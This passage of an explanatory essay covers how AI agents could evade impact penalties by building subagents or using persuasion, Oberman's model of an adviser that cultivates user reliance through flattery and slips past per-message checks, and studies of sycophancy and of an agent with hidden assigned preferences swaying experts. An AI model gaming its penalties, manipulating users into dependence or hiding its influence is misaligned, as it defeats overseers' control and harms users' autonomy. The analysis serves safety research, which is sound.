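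Indexical measures that count only losses are also harder to get around. To show why, Armstrong moves the red button so that the agent starts 15 turns from it, which makes V equal to 0.46, and penalizes the agent only when V falls below that. The spare parts no longer include legs, so the agent has to give the subagent its own and can't walk afterwards. If the subagent doesn't press the red button, V drops to 0 and the agent is penalized 0.46 every turn. If the subagent presses it within 15 turns, V stays up until then, but the button gives its reward only once, so V is 0 from then on.

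A subagent that takes orders avoids the penalty because the agent could send it to the red button at any time, even if it never does. The agent has therefore kept the ability that the designer wanted it to keep. Delegation can hide a gain in ability from an indexical measure, but not a loss.

AUP penalizes both increases and decreases in V, so the subagent has to keep V constant. On a grid where the agent has given away its only legs, the subagent must always be ready to go to the red button on command and reach it in exactly eight turns. Armstrong compares this to someone whose cash is being monitored and who spends it but keeps a bank card.

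His verdicts on whether a subagent neutralizes each kind of penalty are these:

| What the penalty counts | Stepwise baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the world, whoever causes them | yes | no |
| Falls in the agent's own abilities | yes | no |
| Rises in the agent's own abilities | yes | mostly |

The stepwise column is "yes" throughout because the idle agent incurs no penalty under any measure. Naiff and Goel report the result as a contrast between gains and losses, which holds only with the inaction baseline. With that baseline, Armstrong judges that a subagent does not neutralize twenty billion questions or relative reachability. He judges that a subagent probably can be built under AUP, where it mostly neutralizes the penalty. He thinks the result is worse for AUP than for relative reachability because AUP was supposed to limit power.

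Relative reachability avoids this loophole partly because it never penalized gains in power. Naiff and Goel add that such gains also undermine relative reachability, since a powerful enough agent can change the world drastically and still be able to reach any state it could reach before.

### Turner's reply

Turner responded in 2020 with a different penalty. He accepted that a clever agent could game an auxiliary goal, and gave the example of a machine that watches the agent and holds it to its original level of success whenever it starts pursuing that goal. The agent's measured ability would stay the same while its real power grew.

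Turner's remedy was to drop the auxiliary goals and penalize the agent for becoming better able to achieve its own main goal. Let M(s) be the most main-goal reward the agent could collect from state s with no penalty. With a penalty, it can collect at most M(s), because a penalty only subtracts. An agent gains power in order to do better at its main goal, so if M can't rise, the agent has little reason to seek power. It also can't keep a gain out of M the way it kept one out of V. A subagent that held M down would limit the main-goal reward the agent itself could collect, so Turner asked why the agent would build one.

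He then made four changes to the AUP formula:

- The main goal replaces the auxiliary goals.
- The comparison leaves out the reward that an action earns immediately, so that the agent can collect reward but not ability.
- The penalty ignores falls in M, because cautious plans often involve giving up opportunities.
- The scale becomes the amount the agent would lose by waiting a turn, which keeps the penalty from fading as the agent nears the most it could ever achieve.

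The result is

PENALTY(s, a) = λ × max(0, M after acting − M after waiting) / (M now − value of waiting first)

where the value of waiting first is what the agent could collect if it did nothing for one turn and then pursued its main goal. If the denominator is 0, doing nothing is already optimal, and the agent does nothing. With this formula, the agent in the off-switch gridworld disabled the switch only when λ was 0.125 or less, compared with 1 or less under the original penalty without rollouts.

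### Does the reply hold on Armstrong's grid?

The red button no longer matters, since the new penalty depends only on the blue one. With γ at 0.95 and the agent nine turns from blue, M is 0.630. A step towards the button raises M to 0.663, and waiting leaves it at 0.630. Waiting first and then walking is worth 0.599, which is about 0.0315 less than M. The penalty for that step is therefore λ × 0.033/0.0315, or about 1.05λ. The ratio is 1/γ at every later step too, and over the whole walk the discounted penalties add up to about 7.8λ.

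If there are no parts to build with, the agent walks straight to the blue button when λ is below about 0.08 and otherwise stays put. A critic of the proposal had predicted that if the penalty opposes what the reward asks for, the agent will either ignore the penalty or become useless, depending on λ. Another critic asked what it would mean to work on curing cancer without becoming more able to cure cancer. Turner's analogy was a factory manager who must make many paperclips this month but will lose his job if he expands capacity. The critic asked whether the manager could repair machines, lengthen shifts or find better steel. Turner conceded that these were good questions but still thought there was a workable idea behind the analogy.

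With the parts back, the agent can build the subagent in five turns. During that time M stays at 0.630, because the agent could still walk to blue in nine turns and the unfinished subagent offers nothing better, so building incurs no penalty. When the subagent sets off, the agent is idle and again isn't penalized. The plan earns 0.49 with no penalty, and it beats walking once λ is above about 0.02. Turner asked why the agent would build a subagent. It would do so because, unlike walking, watching a subagent walk doesn't count as an increase in the agent's own ability.

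Turner's inequality still holds here, since 0.49 is less than 0.63. But it bounds what the agent gets relative to what it could have got from the start. A very capable agent may be able to take over a great deal before it has done anything, so its M starts high and the bound still allows it to get a lot.

The subagent on this grid is no faster than its builder. Finishing a faster one would raise M and incur the penalty. Armstrong, developing another commenter's point, described a way around that too. Suppose the finished subagent could reach blue in three turns. Finishing it now would make M 0.95³ = 0.86, while pausing for a turn would leave M at 0.95⁴ = 0.81. The builder therefore programs the subagent to wait one turn before setting off if it is finished on time, and to set off at once if it is finished a turn late. Blue is then four turns away and M is 0.81 in both cases, so finishing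 carries no penalty and the builder loses only one turn.

The loophole works only if building the second agent is nearly, but not exactly, the best plan. With an exact tie, the denominator is 0 and Turner's rule tells the agent to do nothing. This defence is narrow, and Turner did not rely on it. He listed the problem as unsolved and largely agreed with Armstrong's diagnosis that AUP fails if an agent can put arbitrary restrictions on its own future actions. He also pointed out that earlier objections to AUP had turned out to concern design choices that could be fixed, and he expected the same of this one.

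### The cost of building, and whose ability counts

Building a subagent takes few resources in the grid, but in general it can take many, and the subagent has to make up for its builder's loss to keep V level. With the 30 auxiliary goals of the AUP experiments, it would have to do this for all of them at once. One reader suggested that the loss might be prohibitive. If an agent could pursue many goals mostly because it could build a specialist for each, then using the parts on one general-purpose subagent would lower its measured ability at nearly everything and incur a large penalty.

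Armstrong concedes that the constraints multiply, but says that the possible actions do too, and that a capable subagent can satisfy constraints a simple one can't. He adds that almost any useful plan will incur some penalty under AUP, so the subagent only has to bring the penalty below what the agent would incur by doing the work itself. This is plausible, but the claim about richer worlds is an extrapolation from worked examples with one auxiliary goal.

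Another worry was that the subagent's program is circular, because the subagent acts according to whether the first agent is pursuing the auxiliary goal, while the best way to pursue that goal depends on what the subagent does. Armstrong replied that the builder wrote the program and so knows how the subagent will react. On the grid, the subagent only needs to get out of the way when the first agent starts to move.

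Another commenter proposed removing the comparison with inaction, so that V could not rise for any reason. But V also rises when a human becomes better at achieving the auxiliary goal, so the agent would have a reason to stop people from improving their abilities. The formula doesn't distinguish a subagent from a person. The commenter compared this to asking who is responsible when a couple's child breaks a vase, which depends on the child's age and many other facts that a simple formula leaves out. Turner called responsibility a red herring and thought a simple measure could still work.

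Turner's replacement has a similar problem because it measures only the agent's ability to achieve its own goal, not other people's ability to achieve theirs. A critic imagined an AI that designs viruses in a laboratory. The penalty would apply if the AI read biology textbooks, because that would make it better at its job, but not if it let a virus escape and caused a pandemic, because that would not improve its position.

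### From optimal agents to trained ones

Armstrong's counterexample refutes the claim that limiting an agent's measured gains always limits the power that results from its actions. On his grid, an agent that plans perfectly satisfies the penalty and still gets a robot next to the red button.

A trained agent may never find the plan. It would have to discover, by trial and error or by reasoning, that building a helper and then going idle scores better than walking, and training would have to reinforce that behaviour before the agent settled on something simpler. Turner later rejected part of the framework, and now considers it a mistake to treat a reward function as the goal of the system it trains, since reward changes the system's behaviour without necessarily becoming something the system wants. If he is right, an agent trained under AUP might learn a few cautious habits and never work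 out how to keep V constant. Naiff and Goel list as an open question whether a restricted system, such as a language model, can bypass an impact measure at all.

A language model may have an easier alternative, however. Naiff and Goel observe that an agent doesn't have to build anything if it can persuade a human to do its bidding.

The penalties developers are likely to use in practice would also be easier to get around than AUP. Suppose a developer penalizes an agent for each permission on its own account. The agent could start a second program under another account without raising the count. Armstrong's agent had to give up control of its subagent because V would have included anything the agent could achieve by giving it orders. A count of permissions leaves this out, so the agent here can keep giving orders to the second program.

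## An adviser that gains from its user's reliance

A penalty on acquiring money, permissions or compute would be zero for an AI that can only send text, because it acquires none of them. Boxing, a tradition in AI safety, treats such a system as safe because its users can always ignore what it writes. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models what happens when they gradually stop ignoring it. In one of his examples, a driver asks an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so the driver stops checking, and a year later follows every turn and couldn't reconstruct the route alone. The driver's goals haven't changed, and no single set of directions did any harm.

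### Reliance as a state that messages change

Oberman splits what a person does in each round into two parts. With probability ε the person does what the adviser's message recommends, and with probability 1 − ε the person does what they would have done anyway. This makes ε the person's reliance. With x for the state of the person's affairs and m for the message, the next state is a draw from a mixture:

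xₜ₊₁ ~ (1 − εₜ) × T₀(· | xₜ) + εₜ × D(· | xₜ, mₜ)

T₀ gives the probabilities of what happens next if the person acts alone, and D gives them if the person does as the message directs. Reliance changes as well:

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ) × εₜ + η(mₜ) × (1 − εₜ)

Here δ is the rate at which reliance fades, and η(m) is how strongly the message increases it. The factor 1 − ε is how much reliance can still grow. If reliance is 0.20 and a flattering message has an η of 0.01, reliance rises to 0.208 when nothing fades. If reliance fades by 5 percent a round, the same message leaves it at 0.198.

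Boxing treats ε as a fixed property of the interface. In Oberman's model, the adviser's own messages change ε, and a higher ε gives every later message more effect, which he compares to acquiring resources. He proves that if the adviser can recommend anything the person could do unaided, a rise in ε never reduces what the adviser can bring about and never improves what the person can secure. The result can fail without that condition. For example, an adviser that can only recommend B, but gains when the person does A, is worse off with an obedient user.

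What the person can secure is the best result they can guarantee for a goal, whatever messages the adviser sends. Turner and colleagues measure power by averaging over randomly drawn goals, whereas Oberman's result holds for each goal separately. His definition also counts control that the adviser never abuses. If every message recommends what the person already wanted, nothing goes wrong, but a person who relies heavily on the adviser could not resist if the messages changed.

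### Answering or cultivating

The adviser's reward is the approval its user gives each message. It can answer, which is as helpful as possible and leaves reliance alone, or it can cultivate, which means sending something flattering that builds dependence and is slightly less useful. Approval in each round is

r = q(m) + α × ε

where q(m) is the approval that the content earns. A cultivating message earns c less than an answer. The second term reflects Oberman's assumption that a user who already defers will question the same answer less and rate it higher.

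Cultivating is therefore an investment. It costs c once and raises reliance by η(1 − ε). Without fading, each unit of extra reliance adds α to the approval in every later round, and with a discount factor of γ those later rounds are together worth γ/(1 − γ) times one round. Cultivating pays when

α × η × (1 − ε) × γ/(1 − γ) > c

For a user who starts with no reliance, this holds once γ exceeds a patience threshold γ\*. With fading included, the threshold is

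γ\* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

In Oberman's worked example, α is 1, c is 0.1, η is 0.01 and reliance does not fade, so γ\* is 0.1/0.11, or about 0.909. An adviser with a discount factor of 0.90 would give up 0.1 to gain 0.09 by sending a cultivating message, so it only ever answers. At 0.95, the first cultivating message gains it 0.19. The gain shrinks as reliance grows and has less room to grow further, falling to 0.1 when reliance reaches about 0.47, after 64 rounds.

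| Discount factor γ | Return on the first cultivating message (cost 0.10) | Reliance at which cultivating stops | Cultivating messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.09 | never starts | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 64 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 229 |

All three rows use the same reward weights and differ only in how much the adviser values later rounds, so a test in short conversations could miss the behaviour completely. A test that began at round 65 would also miss it, because by then the adviser has gone back to answering, although the user's reliance stays at the level the cultivating produced.

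To show what the user loses, Oberman has the person choose in every round between a hard task they value and an easy alternative. Without the adviser, they always choose the hard task. The adviser recommends the easy one whether it is answering or cultivating, so it decides only how much influence to build. At a reliance of 0.47, the person does the valued task in about 53 percent of rounds.

If reliance faded by 5 percent a round, the threshold would rise to about 0.952, and the adviser with γ = 0.95 would never cultivate reliance. At 10 percent, the threshold would reach 1, and no amount of patience would make cultivating worthwhile. But moderate fading can also make cultivation permanent, because the adviser has to keep replacing the reliance that fades. With faster growth (η = 0.1), 5 percent fading and γ = 0.9, Oberman computes that the adviser cultivates forever and reliance settles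 at two thirds.

The example has no power penalty, so the cultivating is not displacement, but the formula suggests how a penalty could cause displacement. Suppose α also covers what the adviser gains when a compliant user does things on its behalf. Such a user is more useful to an agent that loses reward for each new permission than to one that can simply take the permission, so the penalty might raise α from 1 to 2. At γ = 0.90, the return on the first cultivating message would double to 0.18, and an adviser that previously only answered would now cultivate until reliance reached 0.44. These numbers are invented, and no published experiment seems to have measured whether a penalty raises α in a trained model.

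### Checking each message

A designer could check every message by measuring how far it shifts the probabilities of what the person does next. No message can shift them by more than ε, because the person does not follow it with probability 1 − ε. The check that Oberman analyses allows any shift up to the current ε, so every message passes, whether reliance is 0.01 or 0.47. This is close to true by definition, since the limit rises with the influence it is supposed to limit.

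A fixed limit of, say, 0.05 still can't detect the build-up, because a message that flatters the user and recommends exactly what they were about to do raises ε without shifting their behaviour. Agreement might be a good way to build reliance. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research in which people who agreed with an AI's conclusion looked less closely at its reasoning. The limit would take effect only once reliance had passed 0.05 and the adviser recommended something the user wouldn't otherwise have done. It would then block good advice along with bad, because an unexpected warning about a drug interaction shifts behaviour just as much as a harmful suggestion.

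Testing the user's reliance at launch doesn't help either. Oberman shows that, for any level below 1, a patient enough adviser will raise reliance above that level, even if it starts at zero.

### Caps, resets and what they leave in place

Two safeguards do have guarantees in the model. A cap keeps reliance below a set level whatever happens in the conversation, and a reset returns reliance to a baseline after a set number of rounds. Oberman does not specify a mechanism for the cap, but a hospital that made its doctors decide one case in five without the assistant would be imposing something like a cap of 0.8.

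The cap limits how much of their future the person can lose control of. If each round is worth between 0 and 1 to them, the loss is at most cap/(1 − γ)². This bound is loose because it has to allow for worlds in which one bad turn has lasting consequences. In the example with the hard and easy tasks, the person loses 4 percent under a cap of 0.04. At γ = 0.95, the general bound for that cap is a loss of 16, when the whole future is worth at most 20. A cap of 0.05 raises the bound to 20, so the general theorem would guarantee the hospital nothing.

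A cap doesn't remove the adviser's incentive to increase reliance. With η at 0.01, a cap of 0.04 still allows four cultivating messages, and these benefit the adviser as much as they would without the cap.

The reset removes the adviser's incentive to cultivate reliance if sessions are short enough. In a session of 15 rounds, a cultivating message sent in the first round gains 0.097 in approval over the 14 later rounds, discounted at γ = 0.95. That is less than the 0.1 it loses when sent, so the adviser never cultivates. With a sixteenth round, the gain rises to 0.102 and the adviser does cultivate. But an adviser that cultivated for some reason other than approval could still raise reliance from 0 to 0.13 in a session of 15 rounds, or to 0.57 if the user began each session with reliance at 0.5.

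Neither safeguard reverses what has already happened. Oberman's example has a good state, a bad state and no way back from the bad one. The good state might be having savings, and the bad state having lost them to an investment. If reliance is capped at 0.04 and an adviser recommends the investment every round, the savings have a 0.96⁵⁰, or 13 percent, chance of surviving 50 rounds, even though reliance never exceeds the cap. Resets every 15 rounds do no better against an adviser that recommends the investment while building reliance at 0.01 a message, since the savings have a 35 percent chance of surviving the first session. An adviser rewarded only for approval would have no reason to do this in sessions that short, so the case concerns advisers with some other aim.

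Oberman reconciles the savings example with the cap's guarantee by noting that they measure loss from different rounds. Discounted from the first round, the expected loss under the cap of 0.04 is about 8.6 out of 20, which is within the limit of 16. The loss looks much worse when measured from round 50, by which time the savings have probably gone.

### What a memory wipe resets

Oberman describes the reset as a memory wipe, but the reliance in his equations is a habit of the user, and deleting the assistant's records doesn't obviously change it. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people talked with a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's model received summaries of earlier conversations, another's received a profile drawn from a survey, and the third's retained nothing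 between sessions. The third group still felt closer to the model with each session and reported being more willing to take its advice. Neither measure rose significantly faster in the group whose model received conversation summaries.

Advice uptake rose by only 0.08 standard deviations a session. The study paid participants to return each day and had no group without an AI, so some of the rise could come from participants getting used to the study. Even so, the result is evidence against assuming that wiping an assistant ends the user's reliance on it.

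The reset may still remove the adviser's incentive to cultivate reliance despite this problem. An adviser whose reward covers only the current session gains at most 0.097 from a cultivating message in 15 rounds, whether or not the user remembers earlier sessions. So the short reward horizon removes the incentive. Wiping the assistant's memory every evening would not shorten that horizon if the developer kept training the assistant on how satisfied its users were after six months.

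It is harder to say how quickly people's reliance fades by itself. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) twice surveyed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with artificial characters. Of the 439 who completed the second survey, 108 had stopped using it. Heavier interaction at the start predicted continued use (odds ratio 1.95). That would fit a habit that strengthens with use, but also a stable taste that some people have and others lack.

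### Does approval rise with reliance?

The adviser has an incentive to cultivate reliance only if α is above zero, which Oberman assumes without testing. If α were zero, reliance would add nothing to approval, the threshold would be 1, and the adviser would always answer. In the DeepMind trial, people rated the model as more useful and more competent with each session, but rated its responses as no more appropriate. Approval and reliance rose together on most measures, although Akbulut and colleagues did not test whether one caused the other.

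The other assumption is that cultivating reliance lowers approval now, but the evidence points towards a smaller drop than in the worked example. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports an experiment with live conversations in which some participants got sycophantic (flattering or overly agreeable) replies. These participants rated the quality of the responses higher, by 0.38 in the regression, and their stated likelihood of returning rose by 0.51. They also became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship they were discussing.

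If flattery earns at least as much immediate approval as a good answer, then c is zero or negative and the adviser cultivates at any level of patience. Short sessions protect the user much less when c is low. Lowering c in Oberman's example from 0.1 to 0.01 moves the break-even point from 15.6 rounds to about 2, so the adviser would cultivate in any session of three rounds or more. The threshold between 15 and 16 rounds comes from one set of numbers and shouldn't guide product design.

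### Reliance as a single number

How often people follow an AI's advice varies by subject. In a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, gave 2,302 people a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of the people in the advice groups said they had followed the advice. The rate was 73.0 percent for health and 64.8 percent for careers. It was lowest, but still 62 percent, for the problems that people described as most severe.

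These are self-reports about one conversation, and 59.5 percent of the control group also reported following advice from a chat about hobbies. The figures don't measure ε, but they suggest that many people start well above zero, which changes what the model predicts. With γ at 0.95, an adviser whose user starts at a reliance of 0.6 never tries to increase it, because the adviser stops gaining from more reliance at 0.47. It just answers, so an audit for dependence-building messages would find none, but the user is as exposed as if 92 rounds of flattery had produced that reliance.

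Oberman also leaves out people who use advice to form their own plans, such as a driver who guesses from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and takes a third road. As an intentional worst case, he assumes that reliance doesn't depend on the quality of the advice. Real users seem to tell good advice from bad to some extent. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rarely adopted moral advice that came with poor justifications.

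Two further omissions probably make the model too optimistic. The person in it can lose control over getting what they want, but what they want never changes, so the model would not capture an adviser altering its user's preferences. It also omits loss of skill. The driver who has forgotten the route has a worse T₀ than before, so setting ε back to zero leaves them acting alone less well than they once did. Oberman acknowledges both omissions and notes that neither a cap nor a reset would limit the loss of skill.

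The model's description of growth is also simple. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) comes close to testing it. The researchers followed people over 20 sessions and used a numerical setting to vary how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user, which is roughly a way of setting η. Akbulut and colleagues' summary of the trial reports that relationship-seeking had some effects on attachment.

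*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people who talked to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to none. Participants generally preferred to take personal problems to close friends and family rather than to an AI, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and then persisted, which seems unlike the slow climb in Oberman's example. Feeling understood accounted for more than half of the effect, while greater certainty did not account for it.

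### Deference in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines what people do outside trials designed by researchers. The team, which includes researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on whether the AI could be distorting the user's beliefs, making value judgments for them, or taking over decisions that depend on their values. It also rated four conditions that might make this worse, including reliance and dependency. More than 95 percent of the ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

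Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 percent). About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three distortions, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development.

Roughly one conversation in 400, or 3,850 in total, showed moderate or severe reliance. Nearly all involved intensive use, and many users dismissed other sources of help or were distressed by message limits. Some asked whether to shower or eat first. About a quarter had no working support from other people. Conversations rated higher for reliance were also more likely to show the three distortions, though the data can't show which came first.

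Reliance often seems to start with the user. When the AI took over decisions, it most often did so by writing a complete script, such as a message to a partner, which the user had asked for and sent with little or no change. In Oberman's second equation, only the adviser's messages can raise reliance, so a user who arrives wanting to hand over decisions can appear only as a high starting level of reliance.

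Sharma and colleagues also analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs up than average, which supports the idea that users approve of deferring, at least at the time. But approval was well below average when the transcript showed that the user had acted on the AI's words or judgments against their own values, often with regret. Users who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations more positively than average. So approval rises with deference only until the user notices a problem, and Oberman's formula has no term for this change.

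The team indirectly tested whether training on such user ratings teaches a model to cultivate deference. They used a preference model, which predicts the responses people would favour, to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts. The chosen replies were about as likely to encourage deference as replies chosen without the preference model.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. The share also rose within the individual high-risk subjects, so a shift in topics can't fully explain the increase. It could still reflect a change in who leaves ratings, or users becoming more willing to confide in the system.

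The study can't show reliance growing in any one person, because it treats each conversation separately for privacy reasons. Showing this growth would require measuring a person's ε over several months, and researchers haven't yet agreed on how to do so. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that young adults' scores on existing scales of AI dependence did not match how dependent they said they were. Their accounts suggested that how often someone turns to a chatbot, and how that changes over time, may be a better indicator than session length.

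## Expert analysts who adopted an AI agent's preferences

It is hard to measure how much an adviser changes what people do, because nobody sees what they would have done without the advice. Sharma and colleagues' analysis of Claude conversations and surveys that ask people whether they followed an AI's advice both have this problem. Researchers can get around it by choosing the advice at random. In October 2026, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin reported a trial that did this in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, with 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect.

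### The task and the coin flips

Each analyst used a fictional farming cooperative's records to estimate how much an advisory programme for its members raised productivity, then recommended whether to expand the programme or end it. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), they worked for about an hour in a browser-based code editor with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8.

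The analysts had to make four choices of method. Stephen Turner (2026), who is not the Turner behind attainable utility preservation, lists several of the options in *AI advice and expert judgment*. The analysts could measure productivity as yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. They could compare farms by adjusting for known differences between those in the programme and those outside it, or by looking at how much each group had changed over time. Their estimate could cover all the cooperative's farms or only those enrolled. They also had to decide how to weight the data. Neither option in a pair is a mistake. For example, an estimate for enrolled farms describes what the programme has done so far, while one for all the farms is closer to what would happen if it expanded.

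For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and a fifth flip did the same for the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for its side without distorting the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know that the agent had an assigned preference.

Because of the coin flips, an agent with no influence would match the analysts' choices about half the time, even if nearly all of them preferred the same option. Suppose 90 percent of analysts would choose yield per hectare unaided. An agent that favours it half the time would agree with them in 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50 percent of cases.

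### How often the analysts went along

The analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time. OBOZ.UA's *Чи може ШІ маніпулювати нашими рішеннями* gives the rate for each choice as 92 percent for the productivity measure, 90 percent for the weighting, 82 percent for the comparison method and 81 percent for the farms covered.

If 86 percent of analysts choose an option when the agent favours it and 14 percent choose it when the agent favours the other one, the agent's preference has shifted the choice by 72 percentage points. In Oberman's model, this shift is the analysts' reliance on the agent, ε. An analyst who would choose option A with probability p unaided chooses it with probability ε + (1 − ε)p when the agent recommends A, and (1 − ε)p when it recommends B. The difference is ε, whatever p is. In this model, the analysts' reliance was about 0.72, although a single session can't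 show whether it would grow over time.

Oberman's model treats being convinced and simply complying as the same thing, and the trial can't separate them either. However, the analysts who stated a preference before the agent argued its case offer a clue. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, they changed their choice in 60 percent of cases where the agent disagreed with them and 6 percent where it agreed. If the agent disagreed with about half of these preferences, as coin flips would tend to produce, the analysts ended up on its side roughly three quarters of the time. Holding an opinion beforehand made them only slightly harder to move.

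Herdagdelen and colleagues registered four effects of the agent's preference for testing:

| What the agent's preference affected | Estimated effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Which option analysts chose in the four method choices | 72 points | below 0.001 |
| Whether they abandoned a side they had already taken | 53 points | below 0.001 |
| The policy they recommended | 17 points | 0.069 |
| Whether they recommended a policy at odds with their own estimate | 23 points | 0.110 |

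A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect. The first two effects are very unlikely to be due to chance. Researchers conventionally want a p-value below 0.05, and the last two effects don't meet that standard.

### A smaller effect on the recommendation

When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54 percent of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36 percent when it favoured the alternative. Analysts could also recommend prolonging the programme. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports one-sided p-values for the effect on the whole recommendation, including that option, of 0.037 before adjusting for participants' characteristics and 0.069 in the main model. One-sided tests detect only a shift towards the agent's preference, and testing for a shift in either direction would roughly double both p-values.

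The analysts had less room to follow the agent at this stage because they already had a numerical estimate, and the cooperative had set a threshold of a 3 to 4 percent gain in productivity. But the agent had helped choose the methods behind that estimate. In an invented example, the programme raises yield per hectare by 5 percent while farms spend 3 percent more. Yield per unit of cost then rises by only about 2 percent, which is below the threshold. An analyst who accepted the agent's argument for measuring yield by cost would recommend ending the programme, while one who measured it by area would recommend expanding it. Both would be applying the threshold correctly, so a reviewer who checked only that the recommendation followed from the estimate would find nothing wrong.

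Herdagdelen and colleagues found signs that this happened. They could predict 82 percent of the recommendations to expand or end the programme from the agent's preferences on the four method choices alone. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 percent of the time. They label this analysis exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the registered result for the method choices.

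### What the analysts said afterwards

The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately. When asked to justify those decisions, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. OBOZ.UA reports that the agent influenced these analysts about as much as it influenced those who gave it the leading role.

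These answers are weaker evidence than they seem that the analysts were unaware of the agent's influence. When asked why they chose yield per hectare, people normally give a reason for preferring it and don't necessarily name the textbook or colleague they got the reason from. The question about ownership was also about the final recommendation, where the agent had the least direct effect. An analyst who felt that the recommendation was their own may have been right about that, but still missed how much the agent had shaped the estimate.

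### Assigned preferences and a narrow test

The researchers deliberately gave the agents strong preferences so they could measure the effect, and an ordinary assistant might push less. The study used only one task and one model. KIberblick also notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started, which gives less assurance than registering it beforehand.

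Mediafax reports that the researchers recruited 61 analysts, and 11 chose to work without an agent. The 50 who used the agent finished in a median of 65 minutes, compared with 90 for the others. Three of the 50 made serious errors of method, compared with 6 of the 11. The analysts who worked without an agent had less experience on average, so the agent may not have caused these differences. This doesn't affect the 86 percent figure, because it comes from coin flips among the agent's users. But people who choose to work with an agent may be more willing to listen to one, so experts in general might follow it less often.

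Agents can also favour particular analyses without being told to. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) describes tests in which unaltered agents analysed identical numbers under different descriptions. For example, the same election data was presented as American, as Venezuelan or with no country named. The label changed how some agents carried out the analysis.

Different models can share a habit too. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code to predict outcomes such as which children would be reported to a child-protection hotline again. Past records make some high-risk children look safer than they were, because their families received help after an investigation. Without a hint about this problem, none of the first six models corrected for it in the child-welfare or healthcare tasks. The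 five newer models did so in 23 percent of their child-welfare answers and 2 percent of their healthcare answers. In 57 percent of the newer models' child-welfare answers, the text mentioned the problem but the code did not correct for it.

An analyst who read only the explanation might think the code had solved the problem. If several teams used these models, they might all make the same choice and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. OBOZ.UA raises this concern about the farm trial. Herdagdelen and colleagues also warn that AI preferences could settle consequential decisions in science and policy.

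### How persuasive the systems are

Both sides in the farm trial were defensible, so the trial doesn't show whether experts would have resisted a bad argument. TecnoAndroid describes a July 2026 study by Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro that used deliberately wrong AI suggestions. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered hard questions and could always say that they didn't know. They admitted this much less often when they had the AI's suggestions. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for correct answers and penalizing wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly. These participants were not specialists judging methods in their own field, so the result doesn't show that the farm analysts would have accepted an error.

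Hackenburg and colleagues found in a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

Skill at persuasion could increase displacement by making the uncounted channel easier to use. In the two-channel example, cutting the effort of persuasion to a third raises the persuasion that each unit of penalty adds from a seventh of a unit to a third. A more persuasive agent would therefore shift further toward persuasion under the same penalty, provided that the two channels substitute for each other. Neither the donation results nor the farm trial shows whether they do.

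### When honest advice is influence-seeking

An adviser who never changed anyone's mind would be useless. The analysts in the farm trial heard sound arguments for sound options, and TecnoAndroid argues that following a convincing argument does not in itself mean giving up intellectual autonomy. The agent also gained nothing by persuading them, since it was following its instructions and defending a preference chosen by coin flip.

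The analysts' failure to mention the AI agent doesn't settle the question either, because people also overlook influences that have no aims. An article in The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents relied on those prices as heavily as undergraduates did, but mostly denied it, while the students admitted it. A listing price can't seek influence, so an unnoticed effect on someone's judgment is not enough to make an adviser an influence-seeker.

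On the other hand, the agent clearly had power in Turner and colleagues' sense. The coin flips are good evidence of this, since the agent could move the analysts towards either yield per hectare or yield per unit of cost, whichever the coin selected. An adviser that can only persuade people of the correct answer has much less power, because it loses its influence when its aim conflicts with the truth.

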